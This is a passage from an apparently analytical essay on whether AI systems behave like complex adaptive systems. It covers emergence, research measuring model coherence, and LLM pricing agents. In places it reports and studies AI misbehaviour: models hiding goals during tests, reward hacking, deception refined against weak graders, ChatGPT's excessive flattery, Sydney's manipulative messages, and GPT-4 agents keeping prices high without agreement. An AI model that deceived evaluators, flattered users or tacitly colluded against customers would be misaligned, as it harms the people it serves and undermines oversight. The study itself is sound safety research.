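But real food webs aren't random. More rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so the two effects have opposite signs and restrain each other. In 2012 Stefano Allesina and Si Tang worked out the stability condition for a web in which every interaction is between a predator and its prey. If the strengths of the effects follow a bell curve, the left-hand side shrinks to 1 − 2/π, or about 36 per cent, of its previous value. With 200 species it is then 0.49, and the limit rises to about 840 species. Allesina and Tang also found that a realistic food-web structure removes some of this extra stability. In 2016 Claire Jacquet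 and colleagues examined 116 real food webs and found no link between complexity and stability.

So May's result doesn't show that large systems are generally unstable, because stability also depends on how the parts are connected. Engineers use the same square root when they choose a neural network's random starting parameters. If a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random number with standard deviation s, its output is roughly s√n times as large as a typical input. With 10,000 inputs and s = 0.1, each layer of neurons would make the signal ten times larger, and ten layers would make it ten billion times larger. Engineers therefore set s close to 1/√n, which is 0.01 here. This mathematics of large random systems applies almost exactly to neural networks and has made them easier to control.

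Both stable and unstable systems can be hard to steer. Traffic is hard to reduce because it reliably returns to its old level, whereas an unstable ecosystem is hard to manage because a small disturbance can change it a lot. Steinhardt's first step allows a system either to resist change or to overreact. To predict which a neural network will do, we need to know how its own feedback works.

### Is the claim circular, and what about the successes?

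A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that the claim is partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. Steinhardt's definition mostly avoids this by referring only to many components that interact and adapt. But Steinhardt also calls emergence a hallmark of these systems, defining it as behaviour that can't easily be reduced to smaller scales, so the description again depends partly on how hard a system is to understand. A fair test would identify complex systems by features unrelated to control, then count how often attempts to control them succeed.

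Steinhardt's examples can't provide that count. According to the post's contribution statement, GPT-4 produced the examples and the reasons each system is hard to control, and anyone who looks for failures will find them. Successes are also easy to find. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and an international treaty greatly reduced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Seth Lloyd begins *Learning How to Control Complex Systems* by observing that scientists and engineers have been "hugely successful" at design and control.

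The same commenter pointed out that most of Steinhardt's examples describe a single attempt, although people can use what they learn from one attempt in the next. This happened on Macquarie Island. The commenter also said that Steinhardt had got GPT-4 to write part of the post, which suggests that such systems are fairly easy to control.

Despite these objections, the evidence supports a weaker claim. When people try to change an adaptive system with a single method, the system often cancels the change or produces side effects. Success may require good measurements, several methods at once and the chance to try again. The last of these is the main worry for AI, because developers who lost control of a powerful system might not get a second attempt, whereas the managers of Macquarie Island had about 14 years to deal with the rabbits.

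### Where survival and growth come from

Steinhardt's second step, about goals nobody chose, needs separate evidence. One example is that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person passed the virus to about one other person on average, because people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell. Steinhardt writes that society seemed to have a "goal" of keeping this number near 1. Nobody wanted or planned that outcome, so it was a goal only in the sense that a thermostat has one. The feedback loop made many policies less effective, but a loop of this kind doesn't try to gain power.

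Organisations are a better example. The American charity that paid for the development of the polio vaccine turned to birth defects once the vaccine worked, instead of closing. It probably continued because it had staff, volunteers and donors who wanted it to. Living things pursue survival because their ancestors were the ones that survived and reproduced. Traffic has no members who want it to continue and no line of ancestors, and it doesn't try to preserve itself.

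Survival and growth therefore seem to come from selection, or from members who benefit when the system continues, rather than from complexity alone. A single training run has no obvious equivalent of either. Gradient descent changes any parameter if doing so would lower the error, no matter how long the parameter has had its current value. Companies do select among finished AI systems, but that competition is between products rather than inside a network.

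Steinhardt gives another reason to expect such goals. A network might learn to pursue some goal, and staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. This may well be true, but it is the argument from the ideal optimizer. It doesn't depend on networks being complex systems, so examples of ants and traffic don't strengthen it.

### Does a neural network qualify?

*A neural network undergoing gradient based training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the most careful case for calling a network a complex system. It uses a definition by James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner that avoids circularity. Under their definition, a complex system must have many interacting elements, no central control, feedback, and something flowing in from outside. It must also show at least one typical result of these features, such as self-organisation or the ability to keep working when some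 parts fail.

A network easily meets some of these conditions. It has more neurons than a hive has bees, and training data flow in from outside. To show feedback and a lack of central control, the essay looks at how training changes a single connection. If the connection has strength w, the slope of the error with respect to it is

∂L/∂w = δ · a

where a is the signal the first neuron sent forward and δ is the error signal that came back to the second neuron. If a is 2 and δ is 0.5, the slope is 1, and a step size of 0.01 lowers w by 0.01. The update uses only these two signals, and no neuron coordinates the others. There is feedback too, because the signals change the connection, which then changes later signals.

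The claim about central control is the least convincing. Although δ arrives at a single neuron, the training algorithm calculates it from the whole network's error by working back through all the later connections, so it specifies how a small change at that neuron would affect the total error. Bees in a hot hive get no such information, and drivers aren't told each morning exactly how much leaving five minutes later would shorten everyone else's journey. If all drivers were told this and acted on it, a city would have far less congestion. A congestion charge is a crude way of giving them this information.

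The definition also fits a network in training better than a released model, whose parameters usually stay fixed. The essay acknowledges this, and its argument is meant for systems that keep learning after release.

Steinhardt accepts that individual neurons, unlike drivers, companies or animals, aren't adaptive agents, but says that groups of neurons might be. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often come up with reasons to give in to their compulsions, and sometimes resist treatment. Steinhardt takes this to mean that part of the brain can act to preserve itself, and suggests that part of an artificial network might do the same.

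This shows at most that such a thing is possible in a brain. The closest observation in a language model is that some functions have backups. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the parts of GPT-2 that copied the right name into a sentence, and other parts took over. Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, which would favour backups without any part trying to preserve itself. That may be a simpler explanation for the result than resistance.

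Steinhardt also mentions Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which insisted the year was 2022 and urged a journalist to leave his wife. But a model playing a dramatic character could have written the same things, so this is weak evidence of a goal that emerged from the network's complexity.

Steinhardt's other reply is much stronger. A released model is part of a larger system that includes users, companies, other AI systems and the internet. Some users look for ways around the model's safeguards. If an AI writing assistant makes one style easier to produce, that style may spread, enter the training data of later models and become hard to dislodge. This larger system is complex and adaptive on any reasonable definition, even if the network by itself is not.

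One example came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The users were the adaptive part of the system, so this could happen without any neuron being an agent. OpenAI was able to correct this failure of control quickly, withdrawing the update within days.

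### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Steinhardt's case for treating networks as complex systems also relies on emergence. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and large ones have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

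In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to values of p of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent. Measured by p, there was no sudden jump, because each doubling in model size raised p by about 19 percentage points between the two smaller models and 11 points between the two larger ones.

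However, anyone who uses a model for accounting needs every digit to be right, so the model's usefulness can rise suddenly even if p rises smoothly.

Later research supports parts of both views. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when researchers measure them with smooth scores. That year, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it. The predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which is a useful but limited range.

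Chance also affects whether a network learns a skill. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same network on certain artificial tasks from different random starting points, and only some of the runs learned the skill. As networks grow, the chance of learning the skill may rise smoothly, but someone who trains only one network of each size could see a sudden jump in ability.

Krakauer and colleagues think most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In complexity science, they argue, a system has emergent properties only if a simpler description predicts its behaviour without the details. For example, engineers can use quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without following each molecule. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A half-written program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last loop, but nobody would call its sudden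 success emergent.

They also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" systems such as crystals, complicated structure arises from simple parts following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems such as brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from complicated surroundings. If training has put an ability into a model bit by bit, good test results alone can't show that the ability is emergent, so researchers have to look inside the model.

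One candidate is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board, but it developed an internal record of which squares were occupied. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example. Another study described the record as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer's team considers the evidence weak that the network uses the record to predict moves. However, Li's team had altered the record and found that the predicted moves changed to match.

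Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is incomplete, partly because models might have memorised answers to the tests. Memorisation is now a less plausible explanation for the strongest abilities, since AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But these researchers also require emergent abilities to have a simple description of how the model produces them, and a new proof doesn't show that such a description exists.

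If Krakauer and colleagues are right about what emergence is, it should make systems easier to control, whereas Steinhardt treats it as a reason control is hard. The simpler description that comes with emergence lets people steer a system by a few large-scale quantities and ignore everything else. They say such descriptions "provide levers for control and design". Nadaf found something like a lever in the experiment on emergent misalignment, where blocking one pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning eliminated harmful answers. If a network were just a collection of unrelated tricks, developers would have to correct them one at a time.

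### Which safety advice still applies

Steinhardt draws several lessons for AI safety from the comparison with complex systems. If adaptive systems often frustrate attempts at control, but a network on its own isn't an adaptive system, some of these lessons still hold.

One recommendation is that developers should start with strong oversight instead of improving it gradually. This follows from how training works, without any comparison to ecosystems. Suppose honest answers earn a reward 60 per cent of the time, while a crude lie fools a weak grader 90 per cent of the time and a strong grader 5 per cent of the time. Training with the weak grader makes lying more common, and the model can then refine its lies as the graders improve. Training with the strong grader makes lying rarer from the start. A more elaborate deception might still fool the strong grader, but training can't reinforce it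 unless the model tries it.

Steinhardt compares weak oversight to low doses of antibiotics, which let some bacteria survive and evolve resistance. But Andrew Read and colleagues argued in 2011 that aggressive treatment can also help resistant microbes that are already present, because it kills their competitors. Strong oversight could likewise remove obvious deception and leave the deception that graders can't detect. This is a real concern for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about deception before anyone starts grading them. A commenter on Steinhardt's post also objected that no oversight is strong once a model is much more capable than its overseers. The advice to use strong oversight is therefore most useful while people can still check a model's work.

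Steinhardt also recommends a variety of AI systems, so that some can catch the faults of others. This advice concerns the larger system of models and people, which is complex and adaptive. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves a dangerous action 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will approve it once in 10,000 cases. If the second model is an exact copy that makes the same errors, both will approve it once in 100. Models trained on similar text by similar methods probably fall in between. Steinhardt cautions that AI systems with different goals might compete in ways that make overall results worse.

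The warning against self-amplifying feedback loops holds for the same reason, because many of the loops pass through the outside world. AI systems can help build their successors, and text they write can end up in the successors' training data. The suggestion that developers consider not building some systems doesn't depend on the comparison either. Biologists have reason to be careful with engineered viruses because a mistake could spread and be impossible to undo, and the same would be true of a mistake with some AI systems.

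Other advice depends more on neural networks being complex adaptive systems themselves. Steinhardt suggests that a large safe system usually grows out of a small safe one, an idea borrowed from John Gall, who wrote a popular book about how systems fail. On this view, developers shouldn't expect fine-tuning to repair a model that acquired bad goals early in training. The idea is plausible for organisations, where people come to rely on old habits and defend them.

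The evidence from language models is more mixed. Late training can have a large effect, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4 was fine-tuned on ethical advice. OpenAI trained on documents about well-behaved AIs at an earlier stage, but the benefits mostly didn't last. Li, Wichers and colleagues did find that early training can matter, and experiments like theirs are better evidence for this than a comparison with organisations.

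Steinhardt also suggests training models to pursue a variety of goals only up to a certain point, in the hope that they will learn to have limited aims in general. This is less urgent if networks don't drift towards growth just because they are complex. It could still help with a system that has learned to gather more money or computing power because doing so improved its score.

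## Coherence of goals in animals, people, organisations and models

The worry that an AI system might keep gathering money or computing power assumes that it would pursue the same goal for a long time. *Coherence* is how well one stable set of goals explains what an agent does. Bostrom's paperclip-making AI is perfectly coherent, because everything it does leads to more paperclips. People are much less coherent. Someone may save for a house all month and then lose the money at a casino.

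A capable system with one wrong goal might cooperate for years because cooperation served that goal, then turn on people once it no longer did. A system whose actions conflicted with one another could do a lot of damage, but its mistakes wouldn't be part of a plan. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compares such mistakes with industrial accidents. He expects developers to notice an AI's incoherence at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal could surprise them.

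### Three senses of coherence

In one sense, an agent is coherent if it pursues a single goal, as a chess program does when it picks every move to win. A woman who has a job, raises two children and sings in a choir is less coherent in this sense, even if she does all three well.

Coherence can also mean that an agent doesn't undermine itself. Someone who joins a gym every January and quits every February is incoherent in this sense. So is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they own A and will pay £1 for each swap they like, a trader can swap their A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves them with A again and £3 less.

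Finally, an agent may be coherent in the sense that it gives the same answer each time. A faulty program that prints "7" in reply to every input is perfectly coherent in this sense, but it has no goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so an ideal player who wants only to win will vary their choices.

### Asking scientists to rank ants and governments

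In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein tested the assumption that smarter agents are more coherent, with the help of 14 scientists who had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them the hypothesis, and nobody did both rankings, so no one could adjust one to suit the other.

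Within each kind of entity, the raters judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent. They also judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined different senses of the word. Raters had to consider both how well a single *utility function* (a number for how much an agent wants each outcome) explained the entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". One rater might rank a large charity low on coherence because it runs many unrelated projects, while another ranks it high because its departments work well together.

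The choice of entities may also have created part of the pattern. Suppose half of all organisations are clever and half are coherent, with no connection between the two, and that an organisation becomes well known only if it has at least one of these qualities. Among well-known organisations, half of the clever ones would then be coherent, compared with all of those that aren't clever. This could affect the lists of institutions and famous people, though it hardly explains the result for animals.

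For animals, Sohl-Dickstein suggested another explanation. Crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do. Studies of insects give this some support. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, individual honeybees had inconsistent preferences among artificial flowers that ranged from short with weak sugar to long with strong sugar. A simple rule could produce this inconsistency. If a bee chooses the sweeter of two flowers when their lengths are similar, but the shorter when their lengths are very different, it will prefer each flower to the slightly less sweet one, yet prefer the least sweet to the sweetest.

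Nobody has measured the coherence of bees and people on the same scale, so this doesn't prove the ranking wrong. But an animal can seem single-minded just because it does few things, and the survey can't distinguish that from real coherence.

### Measuring how models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

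error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers then added up both over many questions and calculated

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9. But its average output is 10, so all the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

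The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every attempt.

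Their firmest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, for every model and task. Models reason longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

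More mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence, although a commenter on a later critique thought the main result trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes. Suppose a question has four options, and the option a model chooses counts as 1 and the others as 0. A model that is right nine times in ten and otherwise picks a wrong option at random has an error-incoherence of 0.93. A model that guesses at random among all four has 0.5, because its average answer is also far from the right one. So if all mistakes were random, harder questions would lower the score. It rose instead, which suggests that the mistakes on easy questions were more consistent.

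As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Some of the fall might come from mistakes in the official answers. The researchers assumed there were none, but when an official answer is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks were more accurate, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right target before they could follow it reliably. In a revised summary, they describe the overall relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

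Other tests of AI agents also find that reliability is separate from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it every time, and that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and found that agents were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on tasks where they behaved consistently and 41 to 65 per cent where they didn't. But agents can also be consistently wrong. On the hardest questions, 52 of 61 consistent cases were marked wrong, although about 30 per cent of those answers may have been correct, and hard questions were defined as those that models mostly got wrong.

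### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the paper's error-incoherence measure ignores the size of errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet its error-incoherence is close to 1. RobertM sees no reason to conclude from that score that the model won't coherently pursue harmful goals.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued against its training would tend to vary between copies and over time. That is a good answer for harms that take sustained effort, such as a fraud lasting months, but it is less convincing for harms that take only a single action. An agent that deletes a hospital's records once in a thousand runs does serious harm despite its high error-incoherence.

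The measure also treats all variation as error. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that it would count perfect play as heavily incoherent in the many games where the best strategy is to randomise. This matters less for the tasks Hägele and colleagues used, since those had definite right answers.

RobertM's other main complaint is that the research assumes no model will behave well during tests so that it can pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model fits the framework, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. This is true once the model acts on its goal. During the tests, however, it would give the answers its developers wanted, and its only measurable errors might be unintentional. Low bias on these tests is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't hiding another goal.

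*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that paper's firmest result. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make several seem plausible. If so, longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them, because of the questions themselves. The pattern could still help predict how models fail on long tasks, but it would be weaker evidence that models lose track of their goals as they reason for longer.

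Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a system could change from one state to the next, only a vanishingly small share amount to steadily pursuing a fixed goal. RobertM replied that only a vanishingly small share produce grammatical English either, yet language models write it well because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that any useful property takes work to instil. The argument therefore can't show whether reliable pursuit of a goal is harder to instil than the right goal.

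One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, which an earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* had called "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the first summary but defended the research, arguing that companies work to reduce their models' total error rather than to change how it divides into bias and variance. He expects smarter models to get better at what training rewards, and considers it an open question what their remaining failures will look like.

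If training rewards the wrong thing, a model's failures could still be consistent. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted, so their results leave out most reward hacking. They worry that bias from a badly chosen objective would come to dominate as models improve. If their account is right, reward hacking deserves relatively more concern.

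### Do a model's preferences fit together?

Research on models' preferences comes closer to the other two senses of coherence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a single utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Cycles like the one that cost the trader's customer £3 also seem to be rare. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), scores for avoiding them ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.

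But a utility function may fit one set of choices and fail to fit the next. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier research and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders that passed their checks and compared every step with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it when that outcome gets better. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome moved up the ladder.

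| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip on the ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps up a ladder were independent, a model that got each one right 95 per cent of the time would pass only 74 per cent of comparisons. The models are therefore less chaotic than the table suggests. But the largest model still did worse than the middle one, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size.

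Reasoning helped here, whereas in Hägele's experiments longer reasoning went with less consistent errors. The two findings are compatible, because Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget made most models' errors slightly more consistent. Errors became much less consistent when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question.

A model's answers can also be steady but inconsistent with one another. In *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026), models estimated figures for census areas and for the smaller areas inside them, and the parts didn't add up to the whole. In single runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, the mismatch was between 12 and 19 per cent. The researchers then simulated 1,000 perfectly coherent models with the same random variation between runs. None had a mismatch as large as the one in the real models' averaged answers, so averaging repeated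 answers wouldn't solve the problem.

### Less coherent but more effective

Even if intelligence reduces coherence, a smarter agent may still be more dangerous. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, reconstructed its argument as follows. An agent can be harmed only by a more coherent one, and more powerful agents are less coherent, so humans have nothing to fear from more powerful AI. The commenter rejected the first premise, because a person can kill an amoeba by pouring bleach down the drain even if the amoeba is more coherent.

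Sohl-Dickstein already allowed for this in the post by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it has an effectiveness of 9, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent has an effectiveness of 30. If ability grows tenfold, coherence has to fall by more than a factor of ten before the agent becomes less effective. Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring effectiveness directly, which seems right, because neither the survey nor error-incoherence measures how fast ability and coherence change relative to each other.

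Commercial pressure also favours coherence. A customer who wants a program that can run for a week will reject one that forgets its task after an hour, however capable it is. Developers therefore have reason to train models to be at least coherent enough to finish a job, although this doesn't require a single goal that stays the same from one job to the next.

### Are organisations more coherent than people?

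Companies and charities can get thousands of people who want different things to work towards one aim. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that rules about who makes which decisions may let an organisation pursue a more coherent goal than its members could alone. If so, an AI system built from many cooperating models might be more coherent than one would expect from comparing it with individual humans.

The survey is little help on organisations, because at least one rater placed every organisation above every person in intelligence on the grounds that organisations consist of people. Growth can make an organisation less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post judged that Google is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent. Organisations may also drift from their purpose, as the polio charity did when it found a new cause after the vaccine worked.

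Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring an organisation's incoherence by the share of its staff, money or time that goes to activities not directly linked to its mission. This would be better than asking for opinions, but someone has to decide which activities are directly linked. If a quarter of a charity's staff raise funds and the rest work directly on its mission, the charity is either fully coherent or 75 per cent coherent, depending on whether fundraising counts as directly linked.

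Ant colonies provide better measurements of coherence. Adding a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one of the others, shouldn't change which of the original options an animal prefers. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that in earlier studies, individual ants were swayed by decoys and overwhelmed by too many options, but colonies weren't. An ant in a colony may visit only one possible nest and recruit others to it, so it can't be misled by comparing nests. This contrast may exaggerate the advantage of groups, though, because as *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes, worker ants rarely make decisions alone and didn't evolve to do so.

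Groups can also introduce inconsistencies of their own. When recruits to one option bring in more recruits, that option's early lead grows. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues used a mathematical model in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) to work out how strong this feedback should be for a group to find the best option. The right strength depends on the number of options, so a group whose feedback suits a choice between two may choose differently when a third appears.

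It therefore matters how a group combines its members' work. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E of the original, as theory predicts, but left the bias unchanged. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.25 and the error-incoherence to 0.2. The total error falls from 5 to 1.25, but most of the remaining error is consistent bias. Similarly, a company with excellent auditors may make few careless mistakes and still sell a harmful product for years.

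Developers can copy much of what makes organisations coherent, such as written aims, records and separate checkers. Hägele and colleagues caution that an agent can't average over repeated attempts at an action when the action can't be undone, as is often the case. A group can still compare plans before anyone acts. Copies of one model may also have fewer conflicting interests than employees seeking their own promotions, but they are likely to share mistakes, and checking each other's work catches only the mistakes they don't share.

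Organisations are therefore a better guide than individual people to AI systems that include several models and regular checks, and they suggest that such systems will be more coherent than their parts. They are a poor guide to a single model working alone, with no other models or people to correct it. They also give little reason to think that intelligence alone produces coherence, since people have to keep working to maintain it. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that highly intelligent agents might do this work on themselves, much as people do when they form an organisation with a mission. He would treat it as a warning sign if AI systems started becoming more coherent as they became more intelligent.

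## Groups of AI agents compared with markets and societies

A group of AI agents is a much better example of a complex adaptive system than a single neural network, which is a doubtful example at best. An *agent* here is a running copy of a model that works on a task by taking actions, such as setting a price or sending a message. Agents change their behaviour in response to what other agents do. They also respond to incentives, since they tend to choose actions that seem likely to achieve the result they were instructed to get. Traders and citizens do the same, so markets and societies may be a better guide to many agents working at once than to one model answering questions.

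Markets and societies often produce results that no member intends. In a bank run, savers withdraw their money to keep it safe, and their combined withdrawals ruin a bank that might otherwise have survived. If groups of AI agents are similar, they will sometimes do things that developers did not design any of them to do, and developers who test agents one at a time may miss this behavior.

### High prices without an agreement

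In the textbook model of price competition, two rival firms set their prices at the same time and customers favour the cheaper one. If the firms compete only once, each has a reason to undercut the other, which pushes prices down to the competitive level. Firms that compete every day may keep prices high without communicating, because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

Suppose each firm earns H a day while both prices are high and C a day while both are competitive. A firm that undercuts its rival earns D for one day, and prices then stay competitive for good. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much the firm values tomorrow's profit compared with today's. Keeping the price high pays if

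H/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δC/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (D − H)/(D − C). If H is 10, C is 6 and D is 14, a firm will keep its price high as long as δ is at least 0.5.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find such a strategy by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated value of each price in each situation. After setting a price, the program corrects the entry for that price and situation by a fraction of the prediction error. The error is calculated as in the formula for dopamine signals, except that the future value is that of the best price the program could set next. The situation includes recent prices, so a program can react to what its rival has just done.

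The pricing programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, and prices typically settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old price.

If the programs had not punished price cuts, their high prices might only have meant that they had learned badly. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak found that similar programs kept prices up even when they had no memory of past actions, and so couldn't have punished anyone. Calvano and colleagues had better evidence that their programs had learned a working strategy, but the learning took hundreds of thousands of repetitions, which would be practical for few real businesses.

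Language models don't need to practise for so long. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting cooperation or mentioning that the rival was also a program. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself.

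The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first version stressed profit and brought the firms close to a monopolist's profits, while the second mentioned that lower prices usually sell more and led to lower prices than the first. When they repeated the version that stressed profit in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

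To find out why the agents kept prices high, researchers returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The agents' reasoning about price wars therefore affects their prices, but only slightly. The agents also seem to have retaliated only mildly. Even under the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one agent lowered its price by 10 cents, the other typically lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next period. The agents may have kept prices high partly because they tended to stay with prices that were already profitable.

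Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and these agents made none. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, and its answer was no. Several honest sellers could each get that answer, let the model set their prices, and end up overcharging their customers. Agents can also coordinate on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to supply divided the market between them.

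### When the coordination breaks down

Economic theory predicts that firms will find it harder to keep prices high if one is less patient or knows less about its rival, or if there are more firms. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter time.

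| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the predictions held, which supports the comparison with markets. The main surprise was that prices were higher with a third seller, although the agents took longer to settle on them. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

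Theory is less useful for predicting what a particular pair of agents will do, because patient firms can rationally settle on high prices or low ones. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that saw the full record of past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents moved towards the competitive price in another arrangement, in which each model read a summary of past results and gave each possible price a probability, and a program then drew the next 25 or 50 prices from those probabilities.

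A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, which seems wise when such a mundane software detail can change the price.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Societies also depend on conventions, such as driving on the left, that are useful only because other people follow them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would form conventions too. Each population usually contained 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five games, and their instructions didn't mention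 a wider population.

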